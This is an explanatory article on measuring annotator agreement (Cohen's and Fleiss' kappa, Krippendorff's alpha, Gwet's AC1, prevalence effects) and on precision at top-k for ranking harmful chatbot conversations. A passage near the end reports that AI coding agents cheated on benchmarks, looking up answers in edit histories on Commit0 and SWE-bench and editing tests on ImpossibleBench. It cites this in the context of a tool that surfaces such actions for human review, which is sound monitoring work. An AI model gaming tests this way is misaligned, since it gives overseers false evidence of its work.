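With two labels, the chance agreement for pi and the chance agreement for AC1 add up to 1. They are nearly equal in the balanced table, at 0.505 and 0.495. As harmful content becomes rarer, chance agreement rises towards 1 for pi and kappa but falls towards 0 for AC1. Statisticians disagree about which coefficient to trust when harmful content is rare.

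Kappa and AC1 can differ widely even when the imbalance between labels is moderate. The experts in Abdelnasser's study also recorded whether each of 1,440 chatbot responses was a refusal. They agreed 90.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67 and an AC1 of 0.87. These figures imply that the less common label made up about a sixth of the total. On whether the responses were safe, where the labels were more evenly split, kappa was 0.71 and AC1 was 0.72.

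### Several annotators

Three annotators can agree partly, so Fleiss' kappa counts pairs of annotators. If r annotators label an item and x of them call it harmful, the share of pairs that agree is:

[x(x − 1) + (r − x)(r − x − 1)] / [r(r − 1)]

With three annotators, the share of annotator pairs that agree on an item is 1 if all three agree and 1/3 if they split two to one. Observed agreement is the average of this share over all items, and chance agreement is calculated from the pooled labels, as in Scott's pi.

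*SPOT* (2025), a study of French Facebook comments, reports an observed agreement of 0.907 among three annotators who labeled the same 500 comments. 430 unanimous comments and 70 split two to one would give this figure, since (430 + 70/3) / 500 = 0.907. Fleiss' kappa was 0.80, the same as for the balanced table.

Fleiss' kappa has a misleading name, because with two annotators it equals Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa (Gwet, 2020, *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*). It requires the same number of labels for every item.

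### Degrees of severity

Some codebooks ask for a degree of severity, such as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful. Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, but confusing "mild" with "severe" is usually less serious than confusing "harmless" with "severe". Cohen's weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Each cell of the table gets a weight w, which is 1 for identical labels and lower for labels further apart:

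weighted kappa = (Σ w × observed share − Σ w × chance share) / (1 − Σ w × chance share)

The sums run over all cells, and a cell's chance share is the product of the two annotators' frequencies for its labels. On a scale with k levels, the linear weight for labels d steps apart is 1 − d/(k − 1), and the quadratic weight is 1 − d²/(k − 1)². With three levels, a one-step disagreement gets a linear weight of 0.5 or a quadratic weight of 0.75, and a two-step disagreement gets 0 under both.

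The weights can change kappa considerably. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) uses an invented table of 200 cases in three categories, with 70% observed agreement. If the categories were three levels of severity, kappa would be 0.43 without weights, 0.49 with linear weights and 0.57 with quadratic weights. A team should therefore choose its weights before it sees the labels.

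### Missing labels

Annotators fall ill, skip items or label only part of a collection. Krippendorff's alpha can use whatever labels remain, as long as an item has at least two. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

In the balanced table, observed disagreement is 0.10. Expected disagreement is 0.495, the probability that two labels drawn at random without replacement from all 2,000 differ. Alpha is therefore 0.80. When items have different numbers of labels, each item is weighted by how many it has, so an item with four labels counts twice as much as one with two.

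For complete data, alpha is Scott's pi with a correction for small samples. The correction is negligible for 1,000 items. In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two annotators agree on six of ten items, which gives a pi of 0.048 and an alpha of 0.095. Both values are poor, but alpha is about twice pi, which suggests that the textbook chapter is wrong to call the correction almost insignificant for as few as ten items. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) equates two-annotator alpha with Cohen's kappa, but unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha pools the annotators' labels.

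Alpha also works with ordered labels, such as severity scales. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), 16 volunteers scored reports on AI models, with different pairs scoring different items. The team used the version of alpha for ordered labels and found values of 0.75 for reports published when a model was released and 0.83 for later ones. Cohen's kappa and its weighted version don't suit this design because both are meant for cases where the same two annotators label every item.

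Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, deleted half the labels at random from simulated data to test how missing labels affect alpha and Fleiss' kappa. Alpha's average error stayed below 1%. Fleiss' kappa came out 24–26% too low because the team had to drop every item that lacked a label. If annotators skip the most disturbing conversations, however, the missing labels aren't random, and alpha calculated from the remaining labels may not describe agreement on the skipped conversations.

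The table below compares the coefficients for two labels, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of items that each annotator labels harmful.

| Coefficient | Suitable design | Chance agreement | Value for the balanced table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two particular annotators | p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | 0.798 |
| Scott's pi | Two interchangeable annotators | q² + (1 − q)² | 0.798 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Several annotators, equal numbers of labels | q² + (1 − q)² | 0.798 |
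| Krippendorff's alpha | Missing labels, any type of scale | As for pi, with a small-sample correction | 0.798 |
| PABAK | Comparison with a fixed baseline | 1/2 | 0.800 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Comparison with a different model of chance | 2q(1 − q) | 0.802 |

### Agreement on the harmful items

All of these coefficients combine agreement about harmful and harmless items. A company looking for harm may care more about the harmful ones, which positive agreement measures separately. It is twice the number of items that both annotators call harmful, divided by the total number of "harmful" labels:

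positive agreement = (2 × 400) / (450 + 450) = 0.89

When one annotator calls an item harmful, the other does too in 89% of cases. Negative agreement, the same measure for "harmless" labels, is (2 × 500) / (550 + 550) = 0.91.

Positive agreement is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with one annotator's labels used as the classifier's flags and the other's as the reference labels. Swapping the annotators doesn't change the result. Unlike kappa, positive agreement doesn't correct for chance. Two annotators who each labelled 45% of items harmful at random would have a positive agreement of about 0.45.

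### How precise the estimate is

A different sample of 1,000 items would give a somewhat different kappa. The simplest large-sample formula for its standard error, where n is the number of items, is:

standard error = √(observed × (1 − observed) / n) / (1 − chance)

For the balanced table, the standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) / 0.495 = 0.019. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.76 to 0.84.

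Smaller samples give much wider intervals. If the company in the running example labelled 40 conversations twice and the results had the same proportions as the table, the interval around a kappa of 0.80 would be about ±0.19, or from 0.61 to 0.99.

The standard error formula in Cohen's 1960 paper treats chance agreement as fixed, although it also varies from sample to sample. Cohen later helped to correct the formula. In the 200-case example from Fleiss and colleagues, the original formula gives a standard error of 0.062 for unweighted kappa and the corrected one gives 0.054. Both give 0.019 for the balanced table, but the original formula can give a standard error that is far too large when harm is rare and kappa is low.

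Gwet found that the statistics program SPSS and an R package calculated a standard error for Fleiss' kappa that is valid only for testing whether agreement is zero. In his simulations with 10 to 50 items, 95% confidence intervals based on that standard error contained the true value only 56–60% of the time. A formula he derived for general use raised this to 93–95%.

The bootstrap produces an interval for kappa without a formula specific to that coefficient. From a set of 1,000 labelled items, a program draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each item keeps all its labels. The program calculates kappa for this new sample, repeats the process several thousand times, sorts the results and takes the middle 95% as the interval. The same procedure works for alpha, AC1 or positive agreement.

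Abdelnasser's team used this kind of bootstrap on the 500 prompts that two experts labelled and obtained an interval of 0.754 to 0.880 around a kappa of 0.820. The simple formula gives almost the same interval, 0.755 to 0.885.

The accuracy of a confidence interval for alpha depends on what the program resamples. An older procedure draws pairs of labels instead of whole items and keeps the expected disagreement fixed. When Zapf and colleagues tested it on samples of 100 items, its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. Resampling whole items brought this close to 95%.

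When intervals for agreement are calculated by resampling, items that were sampled together should be resampled together. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical AI output, selected data for repeated labelling by section, so it resampled whole sections. Similarly, a company that labels individual messages but samples whole conversations should resample conversations. Messages from the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so treating them as independent would usually make the interval too narrow.

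A bootstrap interval can understate uncertainty even when it is computed correctly. If annotators agree on all 40 items in a small sample that contains both labels, kappa will equal 1 in nearly every resample, so the interval will have little or no width. Resampling items also doesn't show how much kappa would change with different annotators.

### What to report

The table of counts is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can use it to calculate whichever coefficient they prefer. The report should also name the exact coefficient, with any weights, and give its confidence interval and the method used to calculate that interval. "Kappa = 0.80" could refer to Cohen's or Fleiss' version, and the interval might come from a formula that doesn't apply.

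Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting at least one other for comparison. Otherwise a team can calculate several and publish the most flattering. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated AI benchmarks, shows how widely coefficients can differ on the same labels. For one set of labels, the three annotators were unanimous on 84% of items and average pairwise agreement was 0.89. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25, with an interval that included zero, while AC1 was 0.88.

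A team should also report the share of "harmful" labels, which is 45% in the balanced table. It should explain how it chose the items too, because agreement on a classifier's highest-scoring items may differ from agreement across the whole log.

Agreement for each category also matters, especially when annotators can mark several types of harm. They could disagree about most cases of a rare but serious harm without much effect on the overall coefficient. Menzner and Leidner show that, when chance agreement comes from pooled labels, this coefficient is an average that gives each category a weight of 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of "yes" labels for that category. A category marked on 45% of items therefore counts 25 times as much as one marked on 1%.

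Finally, anyone reporting agreement should say whether they calculated it before or after adjudication. Once annotators have discussed their differences and settled on a common label, they agree on everything, so a kappa calculated then doesn't measure how consistently they apply the policy. *Gold vs. Translation* calculated agreement from the raw labels, before a review in which GPT-5.2 helped flag possible problems for the annotators to reconsider.

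## What a kappa score does and does not establish

A kappa of 0.80 establishes that two annotators, using one codebook on one sample of items, agreed far more often than they would have by chance. A company needs to know this before it relies on their labels. If two annotators disagree about 10% of items, and each item has one correct label, at least one of them is wrong about each disputed item, so their error rates average at least 5%. Poor agreement therefore shows that the labels contain many errors. Good agreement proves less, because the annotators may share a mistake and the same two people can get a very different kappa on another sample.

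### When harm is rare

Suppose the annotators from the balanced table label another 1,000 items, and far fewer of these are harmful.

| | Annotator 2: harmful | Annotator 2: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator 1: harmful** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Annotator 1: harmless** | 50 | 890 | 940 |
| **Total** | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The annotators again disagree about 100 items, so observed agreement is still 0.90, but kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.11. Each annotator labels 94% of the items harmless, which raises chance agreement to 0.887. Observed agreement exceeds this by 0.013, out of a possible 0.113. Positive agreement falls from 0.89 to 0.17 because only ten of the 110 items that either annotator called harmful were called harmful by both. AC1 rises from 0.80 to 0.89. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, called this combination of high agreement and low kappa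 a paradox, and the term is still used.

The annotators still agreed more often than chance would predict. Independent annotators with these label frequencies would both choose "harmful" for 3.6 items on average, and these two did so for ten. The simple standard error formula, which exaggerates the uncertainty in a case like this, gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.28 for kappa. The corrected formula gives 0.02 to 0.21, which excludes zero.

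In smaller samples, a single label can change kappa substantially. Suppose two annotators label 100 items. They both label one item harmful, and each also labels one item harmful that the other considers harmless. Kappa is 0.49. If one annotator switches to calling one of the disputed items harmful, kappa rises to 0.80.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) warns of this instability in its own samples of 100 texts from published studies. In four of those studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The paper's coders agreed more than 85% of the time on texts from these four studies, yet Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.45. The rarity of positive labels may not fully explain the low alpha, because the coders had no training or pilot round.

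### How kappa depends on prevalence

A short derivation shows how much of the fall in kappa can come from the sample alone. Let π be the prevalence of harm in the sample. Let Se and Sp be the annotators' sensitivity and specificity, which are the shares of truly harmful and truly harmless items that they label correctly. Suppose both annotators have the same sensitivity and specificity and make their mistakes independently. Each then labels this share of the items harmful:

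q = πSe + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

Both annotators label an item harmful with probability πSe² + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)². Chance alone would make this q², and the difference between the two simplifies to π(1 − π)(Se + Sp − 1)². Agreement on harmless items exceeds chance by the same amount, so observed agreement exceeds chance agreement by twice that. The most it could exceed chance by is 1 − q² − (1 − q)², or 2q(1 − q). Dividing one by the other gives:

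kappa = π(1 − π)(Se + Sp − 1)² / (q(1 − q))

The table below applies this to annotators who correctly label 90% of harmful items and 95% of harmless ones.

| Prevalence | Observed agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement | AC1 | Share of "harmful" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 67% |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 15% |
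| 0.3% | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 5% |

The annotators are equally skilled in every row, but kappa changes with the share of conversations that are harmful. If the company in the running example tested them on the top of a classifier's list, where perhaps half the conversations were harmful, it would find a kappa of 0.72. On a large random sample of its log, it would find 0.04. This also affects comparisons between classifiers. If half of classifier A's top conversations were harmful and only a tenth of classifier B's were, kappa would be 0.72 on A's list and 0.56 on B's. The company might conclude that B's flags were harder to judge, even though kappa was lower only because B had found less harm.

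In practice, the annotators' specificity would probably change too. Most conversations in a random sample are about things like recipes and homework, which annotators would rarely mistake for violations, but the harmless conversations at the top of a classifier's list tend to resemble harmful ones. If specificity were 99.9% on random traffic and 80% on a half-harmful list, kappa would be 0.66 on the random traffic and 0.49 on the list, reversing the order. So the company can't compare the two kappas directly, or convert one into the other without knowing how accurate its annotators are on each kind of material.

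Kappa also does not establish how accurate the annotators are. Two annotators would produce the rare-harm table above, on average, if about nine of the 1,000 items were harmful and each annotator caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest. They would also produce it if 360 items were harmful and each annotator caught only one in six of them, with no false alarms. Kappa is 0.11 in both cases, although the errors are mostly false alarms in the first and all misses in the second.

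The derivation also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If they misread the same difficult items in the same way, their kappa will be higher than the formula predicts, although their labels are no more accurate.

### The dispute over AC1

Some statisticians regard the low kappa in cases like the rare-harm table as a fault in the coefficient. *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter of Kilem Gwet's handbook, presents AC1 as a "paradox-resistant alternative" to an unstable kappa. AC1 is appealing here because it attributes far fewer agreements to chance than kappa does. The annotators agreed that 890 items in the table were harmless, and Cohen's formula attributes about 884 of those agreements to chance, even though the annotators may have read and understood every item.

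Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) say in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* that it might always be appropriate to use AC1. Three evaluators classified 57 medical trials by whether they had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 84% of the trials, but kappa was only 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. They consider the AC1 value plausible because it is consistent with the observed agreement.

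Vach and Gerke (2023) gave the most direct reply in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They point out that Gwet's term for chance agreement, 2q(1 − q), is the probability that two independent annotators with the same label frequencies would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive.

AC1 can also be high when annotators don't agree about harm at all. In an example from Vach and Gerke, two annotators each give the less common label to 10% of items, but never to the same ones. If that label is "harmful", they agree on no harmful items, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. Two annotators who each labelled a random 6% of items harmful would have an expected AC1 of 0.87, close to the 0.89 for the annotators in the rare-harm table, who read the items.

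Gwet's supporters also cite simulations in which AC1 was less biased than kappa. Honda and Ohyama mention these in AC1's favour but note that they covered a limited set of cases. Vach and Gerke object that Gwet measured the bias against a "true" value derived from the same model as AC1, so it isn't surprising that AC1 came closer to that value than kappa did. They leave open whether AC1 could have a separate use, with its own scale for interpreting it.

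Another remedy is to report agreement on each label separately, as Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested in a companion paper. Gwet responds in *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) that a summary coefficient can't answer every specific question, and that researchers who care about one category can calculate agreement for that category.

When few items are labelled harmful, a low kappa mostly reflects poor agreement about which items are harmful. If two annotators have the same label frequencies, kappa equals positive agreement corrected for chance, and this correction is small when harmful labels are rare. In the rare-harm table, positive agreement is 0.167 and would be 0.06 by chance, so kappa is (0.167 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06), or 0.11.

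### An artefact or a fair warning

Kappa can be high even when harm is rare. If annotators catch 90% of harmful items and never mislabel a harmless one, kappa is 0.82 at 50% prevalence and 0.90 at 0.3%. False alarms bring kappa down, because they can easily outnumber the real cases when harm is rare. An annotator with 95% specificity who read all 100,000 conversations in the running example would correctly label 270 of the 300 harmful ones, but would also wrongly label 4,985 harmless ones. A kappa of 0.04 correctly indicates that such labels would be of little use for deciding which conversations are harmful.

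In the study of 57 trials by Zec and colleagues, one evaluator thought that none had randomised communities, another thought four had, and the third thought six had. The published figures imply that the four and the six had only one trial in common. The evaluators agreed that community trials were rare but hardly agreed on which trials those were. The kappa of 0.04 reflects this disagreement much better than the AC1 of 0.88.

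*Move Fast and Mend Things*, published in October 2026, raises the same issue. A language model sorted Reddit posts about harms from AI, extracted details such as who was affected, and wrote summaries. Pairs of researchers checked samples of its output. In a sample with a fairly even mix of labels, they agreed on 90% of posts and kappa was 0.78. When they checked whether the summaries were factual, they agreed on 92%, but kappa was only 0.29 because they considered nearly all the summaries correct.

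Kappa was 0.000 for three of the six details the model extracted, although the researchers agreed 75–88% of the time. In each case, one researcher accepted all the model's labels. The other rejected two of 14 labels for who was affected, three of 12 for the purpose of the post, and one of eight for how serious the author thought the harm was. After discussion, they settled on one error in each of the first two categories and none in the third. AC1 for the same checks ranged from 0.68 to 0.86.

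The paper attributes the low kappas to the prevalence paradox and concludes from AC1 and the observed agreement that the researchers were consistently reliable. This interpretation is reasonable if the aim is to estimate how often the model is wrong. The published figures imply that one researcher found five unfactual summaries in 100 and the other found seven, and that they settled on seven after discussion. All three counts indicate that errors were uncommon.

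The figures don't show that the researchers could reliably identify the errors. The researchers agreed on rejecting only two summaries and disagreed about eight. On whether summaries were complete, they agreed on one faulty summary and disagreed about seven, yet AC1 was 0.92. This disagreement would have given a team trying to find and fix bad summaries good reason to worry. The three kappas of zero are weaker evidence, because they come from samples of eight to 14 labels, with too few suspected errors to show much about agreement on them.

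A company searching for rare harm should therefore take a low kappa seriously and look at the four counts used to calculate it. If the disagreements are mostly false alarms, the company could add examples of harmless conversations to the codebook or have a second person check every "harmful" label.

### Words for kappa values

Researchers often translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a text on medical statistics, presents it alongside Altman's 1991 adaptation.

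| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| Below 0.00 | Poor | – |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that their divisions of kappa values were arbitrary, as Honda and Ohyama note, but recommended them as a useful guide. The text prefers Altman's wording, partly because Landis and Koch's label "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true, and says that neither scale helps much in judging what a result means in practice.

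Labels such as "substantial" and "moderate" can also hide the effect of prevalence. Annotators with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have "substantial" agreement on a list where half the items are harmful, "moderate" agreement where 10% are, and "slight" agreement where 1% are. A reader who saw only the labels would probably think the three results came from annotators of different quality.

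Social scientists often use a stricter convention, requiring a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. In the study of AI-generated images by Xu and colleagues, the experts' kappa for pictures of blind people was 0.65. Landis and Koch would call that substantial, but it falls below the social scientists' threshold for even a tentative conclusion.

None of these scales was designed for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa when annotators have similar label frequencies. Vach and Gerke therefore argue against applying Landis and Koch's terms to AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same advice. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of children's teeth, reports both coefficients because AC1 doesn't yet have its own scale.

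James describes a proposal by Wong and colleagues to judge agreement by repeating the labelling and comparing the results, instead of using a fixed threshold, which is too rigid for subjective tasks. A company could similarly give the same conversations and codebook to a second team. If the second team's labels led to the same choice between A and B, that would be more useful than knowing that the first team's kappa was "substantial".

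### Reliability and validity

Kappa measures reliability, which is how consistently repeated labelling gives the same labels. It does not measure validity, which is how well the labels capture the intended harm. If two annotators think hate speech means profanity, and label every comment with a swear word as hateful and no others, their kappa is 1.

*Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models* (Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recounts an earlier finding by Davidson and colleagues that annotators considered only about 5% of content with offensive language to be hate speech. Two people who labelled all of that content hateful would agree perfectly, but they would be wrong about 95% of it by those annotators' judgment.

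The 2025 study examined whether classifiers that researchers download and reuse detect what their names suggest. Its dataset of 3,481 comments on political news was designed to recreate the training labels of three well-known classifiers for hateful, offensive and toxic content. Five crowdworkers labelled each comment for all three categories, and the majority decided each label. Under the study's definitions, hateful comments had to target a group, offensive ones had to be hurtful, derogatory or obscene, and toxic ones had to be likely to make readers want to leave the discussion.

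The team then recorded features of several hundred comments, such as sarcasm, threats and whom the comment targeted, and tested which features predicted each label. Insults and name-calling predicted all three labels. Targeting a group or an individual predicted the toxic label at least as well as the hateful one, although only the definition of hate mentions a target. Of the 148 comments that the majority considered hateful, 99 were also considered both offensive and toxic, and only 21 were considered hateful alone. The annotators seem to have used all three labels for nasty language in general.

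A further problem with the definition of toxicity is that annotators can't see whether readers leave. They could agree perfectly about which comments sound toxic and still be wrong about their effect on readers. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues cite research by Saveski and others on tweets scored by Perspective, the toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Tweets it had scored as toxic tended to attract more replies and longer discussions than other tweets.

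The annotators in this dataset weren't reliable either. Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.5 for every label, even though they had passed a test on three sample comments whose answers matched the classifiers' predictions. The general tendency of a comment's five annotators to use a label had the largest estimated effect on whether the comment received it, but this estimate isn't directly comparable with the others because it contrasts annotators who never use the label with annotators who always do.

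Higher agreement wouldn't necessarily have meant better labels. If the instructions had told annotators to mark any insult as hateful, alpha would probably have risen, but the labels would have been even further from the definition of hate. James adds that tight deadlines can raise agreement because hurried annotators fall back on superficial cues. Annotators who search for the same slurs will agree more than those who try to work out what a comment means.

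To test validity, researchers have to compare the labels with something other than another annotator's labels. The people who wrote the policy, or the people it is supposed to protect, could review a sample of unanimous decisions, including some where everyone chose "harmless". For some harms, researchers can check the labels against later events, such as whether a suspected scammer asked for money. These checks take more work than calculating kappa, which may be why researchers report them less often.

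### Human agreement as a ceiling

Many researchers assume that a classifier can't agree with annotators more than annotators agree with each other. On that assumption, a classifier that reached the level of human agreement could not improve further.

A classifier can agree with each annotator more often than the annotators agree with each other. Suppose two annotators each label 90% of items correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of items, where both are right or both are wrong. A classifier that is always right will agree with each of them on 90%. If half the items are harmful and false positives and false negatives are equally common, kappa is 0.64 between the annotators and 0.80 between the classifier and either annotator.

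In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to test whether a model can agree with an annotator more than two annotators agree with each other. The two simulated annotators labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on a single feature of each item. Either annotator could therefore label the same item differently on different days. Each labelled half of a 1,000-item training set, and a simple model learned from the combined labels. On a separate test set of 100 items, the average kappa was about 0.16 between the annotators and 0.35 between the model and an annotator. The model had learned how the feature affected the labels, and it consistently chose the more likely label for each item.

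The result held under a broad range of conditions, including when one annotator was stricter than the other. But the model needed access to most of the information the annotators used. When the team hid a feature that strongly influenced the annotators, the model could fall short of their agreement. Richie and colleagues also cite a 2017 review in which Boguslav and Cohen found 20 real systems, across six papers, that had outperformed human agreement.

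Treating human agreement as a ceiling on performance can lead researchers to replace datasets too early. In 2015 Hill and colleagues collected new ratings of how similar words are, partly because automatic methods had already reached human agreement on the older sets. If agreement isn't a ceiling, the older sets might still have been useful for developing better methods.

Agreement gives some idea of how well a classifier will perform. In the first set of simulations, the correlation between the annotators' agreement and the model's performance was 0.48. Mistakes in the labels also limit a classifier's measured score, even if they don't limit how good it is. In the example with 90% accurate annotators, a perfect classifier would appear to misclassify about 10% of items.

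In Abdelnasser and colleagues' study of Arabic chatbot responses, the best classifier matched the reference labels almost as often as the two experts agreed with each other. This does not establish that the classifier was almost as good as possible, and even a classifier that exceeds human agreement can be wrong. If the annotators who label both the training and test data mistake profanity for hate, a classifier can learn the same mistake and agree with them almost perfectly.

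### What disagreement can reveal

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects to the usual practice of treating disagreement as noise, because doing so assumes that every item has one correct label. That assumption suits prescriptive labelling better than descriptive labelling. James cites research that found large differences between countries in how people labelled hate speech in English.

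Kappa can't distinguish this kind of difference from carelessness. Suppose four annotators, two from each of two countries, label 100 conversations, and each calls half of them harmful. Annotators from the same country always agree, but the two countries differ on 20 conversations. Fleiss' kappa is 0.73. It would be about the same for four annotators who had the same views but each made random mistakes on about 7% of the conversations. More annotators would help cancel out the random mistakes but wouldn't resolve the difference between the countries, which the company can settle only by deciding what its policy should be.

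The company can keep this information by storing the share of annotators who chose "harmful" for each item, called a soft label. With enough annotators, it could then see whether disagreement was concentrated on certain subjects or between certain groups. But a soft label of 0.5 from two people gives very little information, and a reviewer still has to decide what to do about the conversation.

Kappa also doesn't show where in a ranking annotators disagree. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) points out that the same agreement score can accompany reliable or unreliable results, depending on whether annotators disagree about the most important items. It proposes simulating how the disagreement would affect the measure the team plans to use.

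Suppose two annotators label a classifier's 200 highest-scoring conversations and disagree about 20. If the disagreements are spread evenly, only about two will be in the top 20, and both annotators' labels will give similar precision for the top 20. But if the disagreements are the top 20, their precision could be 100% by one annotator's labels and 0% by the other's. Kappa for the full list could be the same in both cases.

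## Precision at top-k and the comparison of classifiers

Precision at top-k, written P@k, is the fraction of a classifier's k highest-scoring items that are harmful. It is useful when reviewers will read only those items. If annotators judge 140 of a classifier's 200 highest-scoring conversations harmful, its P@200 is 140/200, or 0.70.

To measure P@k, a team has annotators label the first k items of the sorted list. The team needs only k labels per classifier, whether the log holds 100,000 conversations or 100 million, and doesn't need a threshold or scores that are true probabilities. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a section of *Introduction to Information Retrieval*, notes that P@k doesn't require an estimate of how many relevant items the collection contains. A company with a discovery task doesn't have that number and can't easily get it.

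Discovery tasks take a lot of labor without a good ranking. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (2025) searched two public collections of about a million conversations each for real questions to chatbots that contained misinformation. In a random sample from one collection, only about one conversation in 500 was relevant. GPT-4, a leading model of its day, was less than 3% accurate at picking out the right ones, so the researchers compiled over 200 keywords and read more than 26,000 conversations. This took over 180 hours, or about 25 seconds per conversation. Keywords select conversations but don't rank them, so the researchers couldn't start with the ones most likely to be relevant.

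### How OpenAI searched its traffic in 2022

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI found examples of rare harms to train an early moderation classifier. Self-harm appeared in 0.04% of the sampled prompts, and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. At those rates, annotators would have to read about 2,500 randomly chosen prompts to find each case of self-harm and about 5,900 to find each hateful threat.

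The team instead drew a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and scored everything with its latest classifier. It then chose some samples for labelling at random, some from those that scored above a threshold for a category, and some from those with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. After annotators had labelled these, the team trained a new classifier on the enlarged dataset and repeated the process.

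To test the method, the team ran three rounds, each time scoring 500,000 samples and choosing about 2,000. About 40% of the chosen samples contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of samples chosen at random. The gain varied by category.

| Category | Random samples | Chosen samples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
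| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Hateful content with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |

Hateful threats had the highest ratio, but 0.67% of 2,000 samples is only about 13 cases. When a harm is rare enough, even a large improvement over random reading can leave reviewers with very few cases.

The 40% isn't a P@k, because the team included random and uncertain samples on purpose. Reviewing only the highest-scoring cases would probably have turned up more harm. But the team wanted to improve the classifier, and training on cases it already scores at 0.99 does little to improve it. A company that only wants to find violations doesn't have this reason to look beyond the highest-scoring cases.

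### What a value of P@k depends on

If a classifier ranks items at random, its P@k equals the prevalence on average. The prevalence in the running example is 0.003, so a P@200 of 0.70 is about 233 times the level expected by chance.

P@k also can't reach 1 when k exceeds the number of harmful items, because even a perfect classifier has to fill the remaining places with harmless ones. With 300 harmful conversations, the highest possible P@1,000 is 0.30. A company that didn't know the total would think a classifier with a P@1,000 of 0.27 was poor, although it had put 270 of the 300 in its top 1,000.

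Precision at top-k therefore can't be compared across collections with different prevalence. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) give an example in *Hodoscope*. Their tool ranks the individual actions of AI agents for human review, putting first those that are much more common in one group of agents, or on one set of tasks, than in others. They tested it on three collections in which fixed rules could identify a known form of cheating. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, two coding benchmarks, agents had looked up the answers in a project's edit history. On ImpossibleBench, which sets unsolvable coding tasks, agents had edited the tests.

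| Collection | Share of actions that were cheating | Cheating actions in the top 20 | P@20 | Cheating actions in 20 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 5.6 | 0.28 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 1.3 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

The counts are averages over ten runs. Hodoscope's P@20 was more than four times as high on Commit0 as on ImpossibleBench. But on Commit0 it found only 1.7 times as many cheating actions as random sampling did, compared with five or six times as many on ImpossibleBench.

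The same thing can happen to one service over time. If the number of harmful conversations in the company's log fell from 300 to 30, no classifier could have a P@200 above 0.15. A manager who saw P@200 drop from 0.70 to 0.10 might blame the classifier when users were breaking the policy less often.

Precision at k also depends on the size of the collection, even if prevalence stays the same. Suppose the company scores a log ten times as long, with 3,000 harmful conversations among a million. The top 200 would then be the top 0.02% of the log instead of the top 0.2%, so P@200 would be about what P@20 was before, which is higher for most classifiers. P@200 would therefore usually rise if a company switched from weekly to monthly lists, even if the classifier stayed the same.

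Averages of P@k over several searches have a similar problem. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked texts by properties such as tone or reasoning style. Their method represents a text by the concepts that are active inside a language model as the model reads it. In a search for responses in which a chatbot was stuck in a loop, a conventional method, which matches texts by meaning, returned a text about loops, while theirs returned a text that kept repeating a French phrase. They searched six collections of 10,000 texts each, including chatbot responses, for 30 to 50 properties per collection, and calculated the average P@50.

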